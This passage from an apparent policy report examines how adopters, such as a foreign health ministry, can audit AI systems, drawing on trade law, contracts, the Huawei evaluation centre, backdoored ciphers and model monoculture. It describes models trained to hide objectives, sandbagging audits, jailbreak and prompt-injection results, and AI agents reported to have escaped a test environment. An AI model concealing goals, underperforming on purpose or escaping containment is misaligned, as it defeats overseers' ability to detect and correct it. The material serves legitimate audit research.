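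The CPTPP has no matching exception for investigations, but its ban is narrower, covering only mass-market software and leaving out software for critical infrastructure. Companies can also agree to provide source code in a negotiated contract. In both agreements, the digital trade chapter excludes government procurement, so a ministry that buys a system for its own use can ask for the code as a term of the purchase.

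Negotiators wrote both clauses before large language models came into general use, and it is unclear how far the clauses cover a model's parameters, which are produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Neither clause prevents a ministry from running black-box tests or recording what happens to its patients.

### Contract terms

For a hosted model, the contract may restrict an examiner more than any trade agreement does. Terms of service commonly forbid customers from reverse-engineering a model, and automatic safeguards may block an examiner whose queries resemble an attack. An examiner who deliberately provokes bad answers therefore needs written permission first.

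Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. A person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as important intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

An investigation at OpenAI shows how tightly a developer can restrict outside investigators. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

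An adopter has the most leverage before it signs a contract and builds up switching costs. At that point the ministry could ask for permission to test the service and appoint an outside examiner, a minimum number of test queries, copies of its own logs, and the right to publish what it finds. It would also need notice when the developer changes the model, since an audit of an earlier version may no longer apply.

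### What embedded evaluators owe to adopters abroad

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators could observe models during training, speak to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

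Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, although it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which could give it a reason to avoid findings that put customers off. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on evaluators' independence. It said evaluators should not have other significant business with the leading AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings.

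The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, is more independent in some respects. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though AFP notes that critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space. They can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design.

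Not every evaluator has these terms. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over a whole report, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was still finalising its contracts.

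A foreign health ministry is not a party to any of these contracts, or to the voluntary White House accord in which the companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, so it has no evident right to choose the questions, see unpublished findings or receive a warning. Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to give the public a better account of AI's benefits and risks, and the ministry can read that account.

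Published findings could still be very useful to the ministry. It could never send its own staff to watch a model being trained, and METR's reports may reveal problems that no customer could detect. But a report on whether a model could help an attacker, for example, will not cover how often the model misreads a referral letter in the local language. The ministry has to examine that itself or pay somebody to.

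### Few published audits in the Global South

Very few governments in poorer regions have published such an examination. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. An inventory they cite lists 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

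The difference between the two numbers is large enough to suggest that most of these systems run without any public examination, but dividing one by the other would not give the share that auditors have examined. The count of audits covers several regions, includes commercial services such as facial recognition tested on Indian faces, and leaves out unpublished audits. The inventory covers only government systems in one region, and its compilers often could not tell whether a system was still in use.

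The supply of examiners is just as uneven. A British government study, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, identified 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, with more than 12,500 employees in total.

Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to work out which records in different government databases belong to the same person. Errors in this matching can cause people to lose their welfare payments. Amnesty had the money and staff for an audit but could not get access to the system, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

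### Whether funding is the main cause

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce for lack of funding rather than skill, and that people acquire the skills once somebody requires audits and pays for them. They point to American securities laws of the 1930s, which created much of the modern financial-audit profession. They also cite their own work, including thirteen small assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Small teams completed these on modest budgets, and each took place because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it.

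This is good evidence that audits in poorer countries are feasible. But it comes only from projects that received funding, so it cannot show how often a government had the money but couldn't find a qualified examiner. The authors also have an interest in the conclusion, since Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits.

Some of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own cases show that money is not enough. An international institution paid for the child-welfare audit and secured access to the data, but the commissioning institutions never released the report. The same happened to an audit of a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies. They also describe state capacity as the "binding constraint", because some of their most serious findings concerned institutions without the staff or mandate to act on a system's output, for example by getting a landslide warning to a village.

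A legal requirement is not always enough either. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research which found that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered had published one.

Their practical proposal is stronger than their explanation of the cause. They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of any grant or loan for an AI system, and to settle the right to publish before anyone knows the results. A funder could then secure money, access and publication together. These conditions would have helped with the unpublished audits, but would have helped in Telangana only if the state had depended on outside funds.

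An adopter would still have to choose what to examine because of the cost. If the health ministry set aside 2 per cent of its annual bill of 10 million, it would have 200,000 a year. If auditing one application cost 150,000, the amount the ministry had assumed for retesting one, auditing all 40 would take 30 years, so the ministry would have to start with the applications that could harm patients.

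### Burnat and Davidson's model of lock-in and repair

An adopter that could examine its system may still choose not to if it could do nothing with the findings. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models mathematically how this affects the developer.

In the model, the developer first decides how easy its system will be to inspect and how much to spend on reducing harm. The adopter then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and there is enough evidence of it, a regulator penalises the developer and the adopter can recover part of its loss.

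A locked-in adopter can recover less, because its threat to leave is no longer believable. It therefore gains less from monitoring, so it monitors less and produces less evidence. The developer then faces a smaller risk of a penalty and makes fewer repairs. It also makes the system only as easy to inspect as buyers require, because making inspection easier would cost money and help the regulator. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the paperwork meets the requirement but the developer repairs less than would be best for society.

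Their worked example uses these rules:

- Probability of harm = 0.6 − repair
- Probability of evidence = 1 − e^−(ease of inspection + monitoring)
- Share of the full recovery that the adopter can still obtain = 1 ÷ (1 + switching cost)

Buyers require an ease of inspection of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example gives these results in three settings:

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Repair | Expected harm |
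|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower lock-in, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower lock-in with an independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

With a switching cost of 9, the adopter can get only a tenth of the full recovery, so it hardly monitors. The probability of evidence is 1 − e^−0.23, or about 0.21. The developer's repair is slightly higher, at 0.23, because repairs also give the adopter less reason to monitor, which further lowers the developer's risk. Expected harm is 0.6 − 0.23 = 0.37.

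When the switching cost falls to 1, the adopter can obtain half the full recovery. It monitors about three times as much, and expected harm falls by roughly a quarter. Portability rules aim to reduce switching costs in this way. But by the same equations, harm would still be about 0.21 with a switching cost of zero, so lock-in explains only part of the harm.

In the last setting, an independent audit adds 1 to the developer's risk of a penalty, and the developer removes all the harm. The adopter stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. The audit alone causes this result. Burnat and Davidson show that an audit strength of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm in their example at any level of lock-in.

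An adopter without an independent auditor could raise its own inspection requirement. In the example, raising it from 0.2 to about 0.92 would also bring harm to zero. However, the developer would accept only if the contract were worth about five times as much to it as in the high lock-in setting. A large buyer's contract might be worth that much, but the developer could turn a small country's ministry away.

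Burnat and Davidson call the example illustrative and did not calibrate its numbers to real systems, so readers can't take 0.37 as the actual risk from a locked-in system or convert an audit strength of 0.42 into a number of inspections. The zero-harm result also depends on the assumption that enough spending can remove every risk.

The model has only one developer and one period, and both limits could make it too pessimistic. With competition, a rival might win customers by offering better inspection. Over several periods, a developer might make repairs to protect its reputation and win the next contract. But everyone in the model knows how risky the system is, while a real developer may know about faults it has not disclosed. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit can become a formality, in which case it adds little to the developer's risk.

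For foreign adopters, the assumption about penalties may matter most. If no regulator can penalise the developer for harm in the ministry's country, the developer in the model makes no repairs and expected harm stays at 0.6, however good the audits are. The ministry could partly replace the regulator with a contract that makes the developer pay when the system causes harm. In the example, an expected payment of 0.3 per unit of harm would lead the developer to halve the harm, if the ministry could prove the harm and collect the money.

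## Judging what an examination can and cannot find

Other people can usually confirm a fault that examiners find, but if examiners find nothing, the system may be sound, or they may have used the wrong tools or looked at the wrong copy. An adopter therefore has to judge how likely the examination was to find a fault if there was one. Telephone equipment and encryption provide useful evidence because, in several cases, people eventually learned what examiners had missed or kept to themselves.

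### Britain's examination of Huawei's equipment

Britain's examination of Huawei's telephone network equipment is probably the fullest that any state is known to have made of a foreign design it had already adopted. Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of such equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but British officials led the appointment of its senior staff. An oversight board has reported on the centre every year since 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chairs the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

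*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes how the government tried to make a Huawei-owned centre trustworthy. All permanent staff needed the security clearance required of British intelligence officers, which typically took six months to get. Three recruits failed it in 2017 and had to leave. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not using money, hiring or delays to influence the centre's work, and in 2018 it found only minor weaknesses in record-keeping. The NCSC judged the staff's technical ability separately.

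At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). They completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 the year before, and the NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Their building was secure enough that Huawei let them keep all its source code there, and it had room for working copies of British operators' networks. Few adopters could afford anything similar. The invented health ministry's audit budget of 200,000 a year might pay for two or three such specialists.

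### Proving that the examined code was the running code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, which a machine runs. Examiners who find no fault in the source code have learned little about the network if its equipment runs a binary made from different code.

The centre's solution was to build its own binary from the source code and compare it with the one that Huawei supplied to operators. The two could differ, as long as the examiners could explain any differences. The board calls this "binary equivalence".

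The comparison kept failing. Huawei's headquarters had at first sent the centre only an extract of the source code. By December 2017 it had sent everything again, and all the new packages contained more code than the old ones. Huawei also could not reliably build the same binary twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2019 that some of Huawei's compiling tools gave different results depending on the machine's settings, and that its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. By mid-2018 Huawei and the centre had produced a repeatable build for one of four trial products, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software that their networks did not have.

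In 2018 the board therefore said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, mainly because nobody could trace the inspected source code to the programs in the network. It also worried that Huawei's products contained outside software whose maker would stop supporting it before the products reached the end of their lives. Neither reason reflected badly on the examiners, whose work the board praised as world-class.

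Matters improved slowly. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight builds to their source code, which gave confidence that it had inspected those particular products. But Huawei had achieved this through a special project, and the NCSC wanted it to be a routine result of the company's engineering. Huawei promised matching builds for all network products it officially released in Britain from December 2020.

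### What the centre learned from the code

A match between source code and binary shows that examiners read the right code, but that code can still be bad. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. It found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in one release of the software for a 4G base station. The copies came from four versions of OpenSSL. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

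The examiners also found code that could mislead a reader. Copying data in memory is risky if the program does not check that the data will fit. Huawei's rules required programmers to use a safe copying function that makes this check. In some places, a programmer had defined a function with "safe" in its name that called an unsafe one without making the check. An examiner who searched the source code for unsafe functions could miss these calls, but they remained in the binary. In the binary for one circuit board that handled messages from untrusted sources, about 11 per cent of direct calls to copying functions were unsafe.

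The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors (deliberate hidden ways in). This goes beyond the NCSC's conclusion, which covered only the defects the examiners had found. They might not have seen all the code, and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

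The centre's findings were hard to apply elsewhere. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four British operators. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this, so the board could not rely on examinations in other countries. A government that hopes to rely on Britain's findings likewise lacks evidence that its own equipment matches what Britain examined.

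The HCSEC Oversight Board argued that finding so many problems showed the arrangement was working. Operators knew what was wrong with their equipment, and the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair. But the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products during 2020, a decade after the centre opened. By then American sanctions were forcing Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC doubted that it could provide sufficient assurance for some new products. The government decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. The examinations had given Britain detailed knowledge of particular versions, but much of it would not apply to redesigned ones.

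### GEA-1, a phone cipher with a hidden limit

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. If the key is 64 bits (binary digits) long, an attacker has 2^64 possible keys to try. If the cipher is good, no method of attack is much faster than trying every key.

In 1998, a group of experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed GEA-1, a cipher for mobile internet connections on 2G networks. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that GEA-1 offered only 40 bits of security despite its 64-bit key.

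GEA-1 uses the key and some public information to fill three stores of bits, called registers. Two registers hold 64 bits between them and should be able to start in about 2^64 combinations, but the way GEA-1 fills them allows only 2^40. An attacker with a large table prepared in advance can therefore recover the key after roughly 2^40 trials. A machine that made a billion trials a second would need about 18 minutes for 2^40 trials and 585 years for 2^64.

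To test whether GEA-1's weakness could be an accident, the researchers tried a million random designs for its two registers. None came close to being as weak. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds to picking all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row. Export rules also provided a plausible motive. ETSI's specification required a cipher that manufacturers could export under the rules of the time, and French rules from 1998 were more lenient towards ciphers that an attacker could break in 2^40 trials. The specification did not state an exact limit, so Beierle and colleagues regard the French rules as an indication of why GEA-1 was weak.

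ETSI's evaluators examined GEA-1 in 1998 and judged its protection against eavesdropping adequate. They may have known about the limit and considered it acceptable for the cipher's purpose. Outsiders could not check, because ETSI kept the cipher secret. In 2011 Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette worked out much of its structure and broke it live on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the details of the attack. Beierle and colleagues obtained the full design from an anonymous source and confirmed that it was genuine by testing it with commercial phones. ETSI had barred phone makers from including GEA-1 from 2013, but every phone in these tests still supported it.

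### TEA1, a radio cipher with a shortened key

Police forces, emergency services and armed forces in many countries use TETRA, a European radio standard, as do airports, ports and utilities. The standard is public, but ETSI kept its ciphers secret. According to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them.

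One of these ciphers, TEA1, has an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before use. An ordinary laptop can search the remaining 4.3 billion or so possibilities in a minute. Crypto Museum, a Dutch website on the history of encryption, says Philips developed TEA1 for ETSI in 1996 and 1997. One of the developers told the museum that the reduction was necessary for export approval, appeared in ETSI's specification and was clearly visible in the code. Other members of ETSI's expert group evaluated the cipher, but no outside researcher did.

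Some people outside the group also had some idea of its weakness. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that described the encryption in Italian TETRA radios for Iran as "less than 40-bits".

Three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, made TETRA's shortened key public on 24 July 2023. *All cops are broadcasting* presents their analysis, the first in-depth public study of TETRA's security. They had recovered the secret ciphers by reverse engineering, or working out a design from a finished product. Midnight Blue calls the shortened key a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s. The researchers responded by running their code-breaking program on a laptop from 1998.

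The disagreement over the word matters less to an adopter than the difference between an 80-bit key and a 32-bit one. A railway or electricity company that knew about the shorter key could have added its own encryption or chosen another cipher. TETRA also does not authenticate each transmission, so an attacker on the network could send false messages as well as eavesdrop, according to Hackaday. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that pipelines, railways and electric grids around the world use TEA1, and that ETSI published the ciphers only after the reverse engineering.

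### Dual_EC, a flaw in a public standard

Encryption needs random numbers for its keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, had promoted one of them, Dual_EC.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, called P and Q, and the standard gave their values without showing how they were chosen. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out at a cryptography conference that P is a multiple of Q. Anyone who had chosen the points together could know the multiplier and use it to predict all of Dual_EC's later output after seeing about 32 bytes. Working out the multiplier from the points alone is not practical.

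Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of planting a backdoor, and they had no way to prove that anyone had. Statistical tests could not help either, because the output looks much the same whether or not somebody knows the multiplier. Evidence from outside the design changed opinion. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and it withdrew the algorithm in April 2014.

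Meanwhile, some companies had continued to use Dual_EC. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its toolkits under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that somebody had replaced Juniper's value of Q. Anyone who knew the multiplier for the new Q could have decrypted customers' traffic.

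### Who looked and who told

| | GEA-1 | TEA1 | Dual_EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1998 | 1996–97 | 2006 |
| Flaw | 40 bits of security from a 64-bit key | 80-bit key reduced to 32 bits | Predictable to anyone who knows a secret multiplier |
| Who could examine the design | ETSI's experts and equipment makers | ETSI's experts, radio makers and others bound to secrecy | Anyone |
| What exposed the flaw | Reverse engineering, then a copy from an anonymous source | Reverse engineering | Two researchers who studied the published standard |
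| Time until a public explanation | About 23 years | About 26 years | About 14 months |

Publishing a design seems to have let outsiders explain its flaws much sooner. Three cases can't prove this, and we know about them only because somebody eventually found the flaw. Still, the delays over GEA-1 and TEA1 are hard to blame on a lack of skill. Experts had seen both designs from the start, and at least some of those who worked on TEA1 knew about its shortened key. The experts had no duty to tell the railways and phone users who relied on the ciphers.

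An adopter should therefore ask who examined a system, for whom, and whether they were free to publish. It should also ask the developer to explain choices that look arbitrary. If NIST had published a verifiable random method for choosing P and Q, users of Dual_EC would have had much less reason to worry about a hidden multiplier.

### Why open parameters are hard to read

An adopter of an open-weight AI model can identify what is running, which was a problem for the Huawei centre. It can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the parameter file its examiners tested and check that it matches the fingerprint of the file in use. With a hosted model, it generally has to trust the developer that the two are the same.

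Reading a model's parameters is much harder than reading source code. To make a system reject letters without a date, a programmer writes a rule that another programmer can find. A model contains billions of numbers, and its behaviour depends on large groups of them acting together, so no single number holds such a rule, and changing one usually has no visible effect. Researchers have tools that find patterns in a model's internal calculations and link some of them to recognisable ideas, but they give only a partial account.

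Examiners also cannot easily repeat the centre's comparison by retraining the model from scratch. Even with the training data and the money for a full training run, they could end up with different parameters because of small differences in the order of calculations. Theoretical work in cryptography shows that a developer could plant behaviour in a model that no efficient test would find.

### Searching for a hidden objective

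In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether examiners could find out what a model had learned to pursue. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score another model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models had odd preferences, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it did not belong. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to satisfy some of the preferences and to conceal why. It also acted on preferences it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of satisfying reward models.

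Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They questioned the model, searched the data and used tools for studying its internal calculations. The fourth team had only black-box access and no training data, and it failed.

This supports the case for more access, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. The successful teams also had training data, which adopters can rarely get and which included documents describing the odd preferences.

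Later in 2025 Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. An agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. So a single failed search was weak evidence that the model had no hidden objective, even though the agents had tools for examining its inner workings.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. They then gave an AI agent different sets of tools and counted how often it identified the planted behaviour.

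The results complicate the lesson of the 2025 exercise. The agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used a second model to generate many varied questions. Tools that examined the models' internal calculations sometimes helped, but several that gave useful evidence on their own did not make the agent more successful, possibly because it used that evidence poorly. The agent also found the planted behaviour more easily in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on examples of it.

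Britain's AI Security Institute ran a related exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), on models that deliberately perform below their ability. One group of researchers prepared the models, and a second group could not reliably identify which ones were underperforming. Some models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat black-box tests. Further training on correct answers restored the hidden ability more reliably, but it also improved some honest models, so it could raise false alarms.

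In all these exercises the researchers knew what they had planted, so they could measure how often examiners missed it. A ministry that audits a real model doesn't know in advance what faults it contains, but it could ask its auditors to include a few models with planted faults among those they test and to report how many they catch.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Governments have tested several widely used open-weight models, mostly by measuring their behaviour on chosen tasks. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI downloaded the parameters and ran the models itself, then compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation covered general ability, cost, security and political content.

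In CAISI's security tests, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often.

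The department that published these results also promotes American AI exports, so an adopter might want to check the results independently. It can try, because the parameters are public. How much each result matters also depends on how the adopter uses the model. A ministry that uses a model to sort letters may care little about how the model responds to requests for help with a crime, but hidden instructions in the letters matter if outsiders write them.

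In 2025, a group of national AI institutes led by Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker on average in languages other than English. The institutes used a model to grade the answers, but found that people still had to check its judgements. These tests are closer to what a foreign ministry needs, though they covered harms such as crime and privacy violations, not errors in medical letters.

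Neither evaluation tested for behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike described a possible example in DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of ordinary tests. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of the model's political training. A tester who used only ordinary requests would have recorded the 19 per cent rate and had no reason to suspect that mentioning Tibet would raise it.

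### What a clean result entitles an adopter to believe

Suppose the health ministry's examiners give its triage application 3,000 referral letters and find no dangerous errors. If the letters are a random sample of those the ministry receives, the examiners can use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of dangerous errors is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. If the ministry receives 500,000 letters a year, the application could still make as many as 500 dangerous errors in that time.

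The rule is much less informative about faults with rare triggers. If a fault appears only when a letter contains a phrase found in one letter in a million, a sample of 3,000 letters has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including the phrase. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it in as many new letters as they like, so its rarity in past letters offers no protection against them.

The more often an audit method finds hidden faults, the stronger the evidence a clean result provides. Nobody has a good estimate of how common such faults are, but suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 comparable models have one and that the method never raises a false alarm. A method that finds 42 per cent of faults, as Anthropic's combined agents did with their one test model, would catch about two of the five faulty models and pass the other three. About 3 per cent of the models that pass would then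 be faulty, compared with 5 per cent before the audit. A method that finds 90 per cent of faults would reduce the figure to about 0.5 per cent.

Any change to the model makes a clean result less reliable. After fine-tuning, the ministry has to repeat at least the most important tests. With a hosted model, it can watch for unannounced changes by sending the same test letters every week and comparing the answers.

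After thorough black-box tests, the ministry can reasonably believe that its application rarely makes the errors it tested for, on letters like those in the sample. If examiners with white-box access also search for hidden behaviour and find none, the ministry can be somewhat more confident, depending on how many planted faults the same examiners catch. It still cannot conclude that the model contains no backdoor. Where a missed fault could kill a patient, the ministry needs a safeguard that works even if the model is wrong, such as a nurse who reads every letter the application has marked as routine.

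## Estimating how far one shared flaw spreads

A fault that the health ministry's examiners miss is probably also present in other adopters' systems built from the same blueprint. The damage depends on how often different adopters' systems fail on the same cases, which is hard to tell from a list of suppliers. Systems that share a model may rarely fail together because they do different work, and nearly the same mistakes may appear in systems built on rival models.

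### Ten adopters with the same error rate

Suppose ten adopters each run a system that errs on 5 per cent of cases, and every case goes to all ten. The average is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 errors per case whether the adopters share one system or use ten separate ones, but sharing changes how the errors cluster.

| | One shared system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
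| Chance that at least one adopter errs | 5% | about 40% |
| Chance that all ten err | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Variance of the number of errors | 4.75 | 0.475 |

Variance measures how widely the number of errors varies around its average. With a shared system, either none of the ten adopters errs or all of them do, so the variance is 10² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75. With independent systems, it is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.475. Real systems fall between these two cases. If the errors of any two adopters have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.475 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 1.33, nearly three times the independent figure.

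The shared system is worse only if ten errors at once do more than ten times the harm of one. That is the case when a creditworthy borrower needs one loan and applies to ten banks, because one wrong refusal is a nuisance but ten leave the borrower without a loan. If ten offices each print the wrong date on a letter, the total harm is only ten times that of one wrong date.

The ten health ministries don't receive the same patients' letters, so for them the calculation applies to kinds of letter, such as those with an unusual abbreviation. A shared fault in handling one kind could delay urgent patients in ten countries in the same week, when no country has staff to lend to the others.

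### Sharing a model, an ancestor or training data

Adopters may use the same model, as 28 of the ministry's applications do. They may instead use different models derived from one ancestor, or unrelated models trained on much of the same data. Training data often overlaps because most developers collect text from the public internet.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared components make systems fail the same people. They divided the share of people failed by every system by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. For example, if two systems each fail 5 per cent of people and their failures are unrelated, both would fail the same person 0.25 per cent of the time. If both fail the same 1 per cent of people instead, the ratio is 4.

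The researchers trained models on German credit records and American census surveys. With the census data, separate models predicted whether people had jobs, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. The models learned either from the same people's records or from different people in the same population. Sharing records usually raised the ratio but hardly changed the models' error rates, so an adopter that checked only accuracy would have missed the increase. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups can overlook people whom every system fails.

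Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically why extra models may not help. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and the training data covers 1,000 randomly chosen patients. The chance that it includes nobody with the condition is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. With 10,000 patients, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the data includes nobody with the condition, ten models trained on it could all fail these patients. Retraining on the same data can help only when a failure comes from chance in the training process, such as the model's random starting values.

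Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results for models derived from a shared ancestor. When the task was to spot earrings and necklaces in pictures of celebrities, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than derivatives of CLIP, a widely used image model. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the small celebrity dataset, while CLIP's much broader training kept its derivatives from doing so.

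The method of adaptation also mattered. For both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, failures overlapped more when researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged parent than when they fine-tuned all the parent's parameters. But for RoBERTa, a method that left 99.92 per cent of the parent's parameters unchanged produced about as little overlap as full fine-tuning. The proportion of parameters a derivative keeps is therefore a poor guide to how many of its parent's failures it inherits. These models are small by present standards, and the experiments did not include the low-rank adapters that many adopters now use.

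### When everyone adopts the more accurate algorithm

The ten-adopter calculation gives every system the same error rate, but adopters usually choose a shared model because it is better than anything they could build. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing such a model can still leave everyone worse off.

In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rely on its own recruiters or on a more accurate algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

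Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either employer. In the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, recruiters put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The average value of the person hired is then:

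| Choice | Average value of the hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 6.21 for each employer |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 6.41 for that employer, 6.14 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.19 for each employer |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 6.19 instead of 6.21. They do worse because an employer that hires second from a shared ranking takes the next name down. Separate recruiters would assess the candidates afresh and sometimes find a strong one the other employer had missed.

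Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, whatever the recruiters' accuracy, there is some higher accuracy for the algorithm at which this happens. Their proof needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in each is better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking.
- An employer that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

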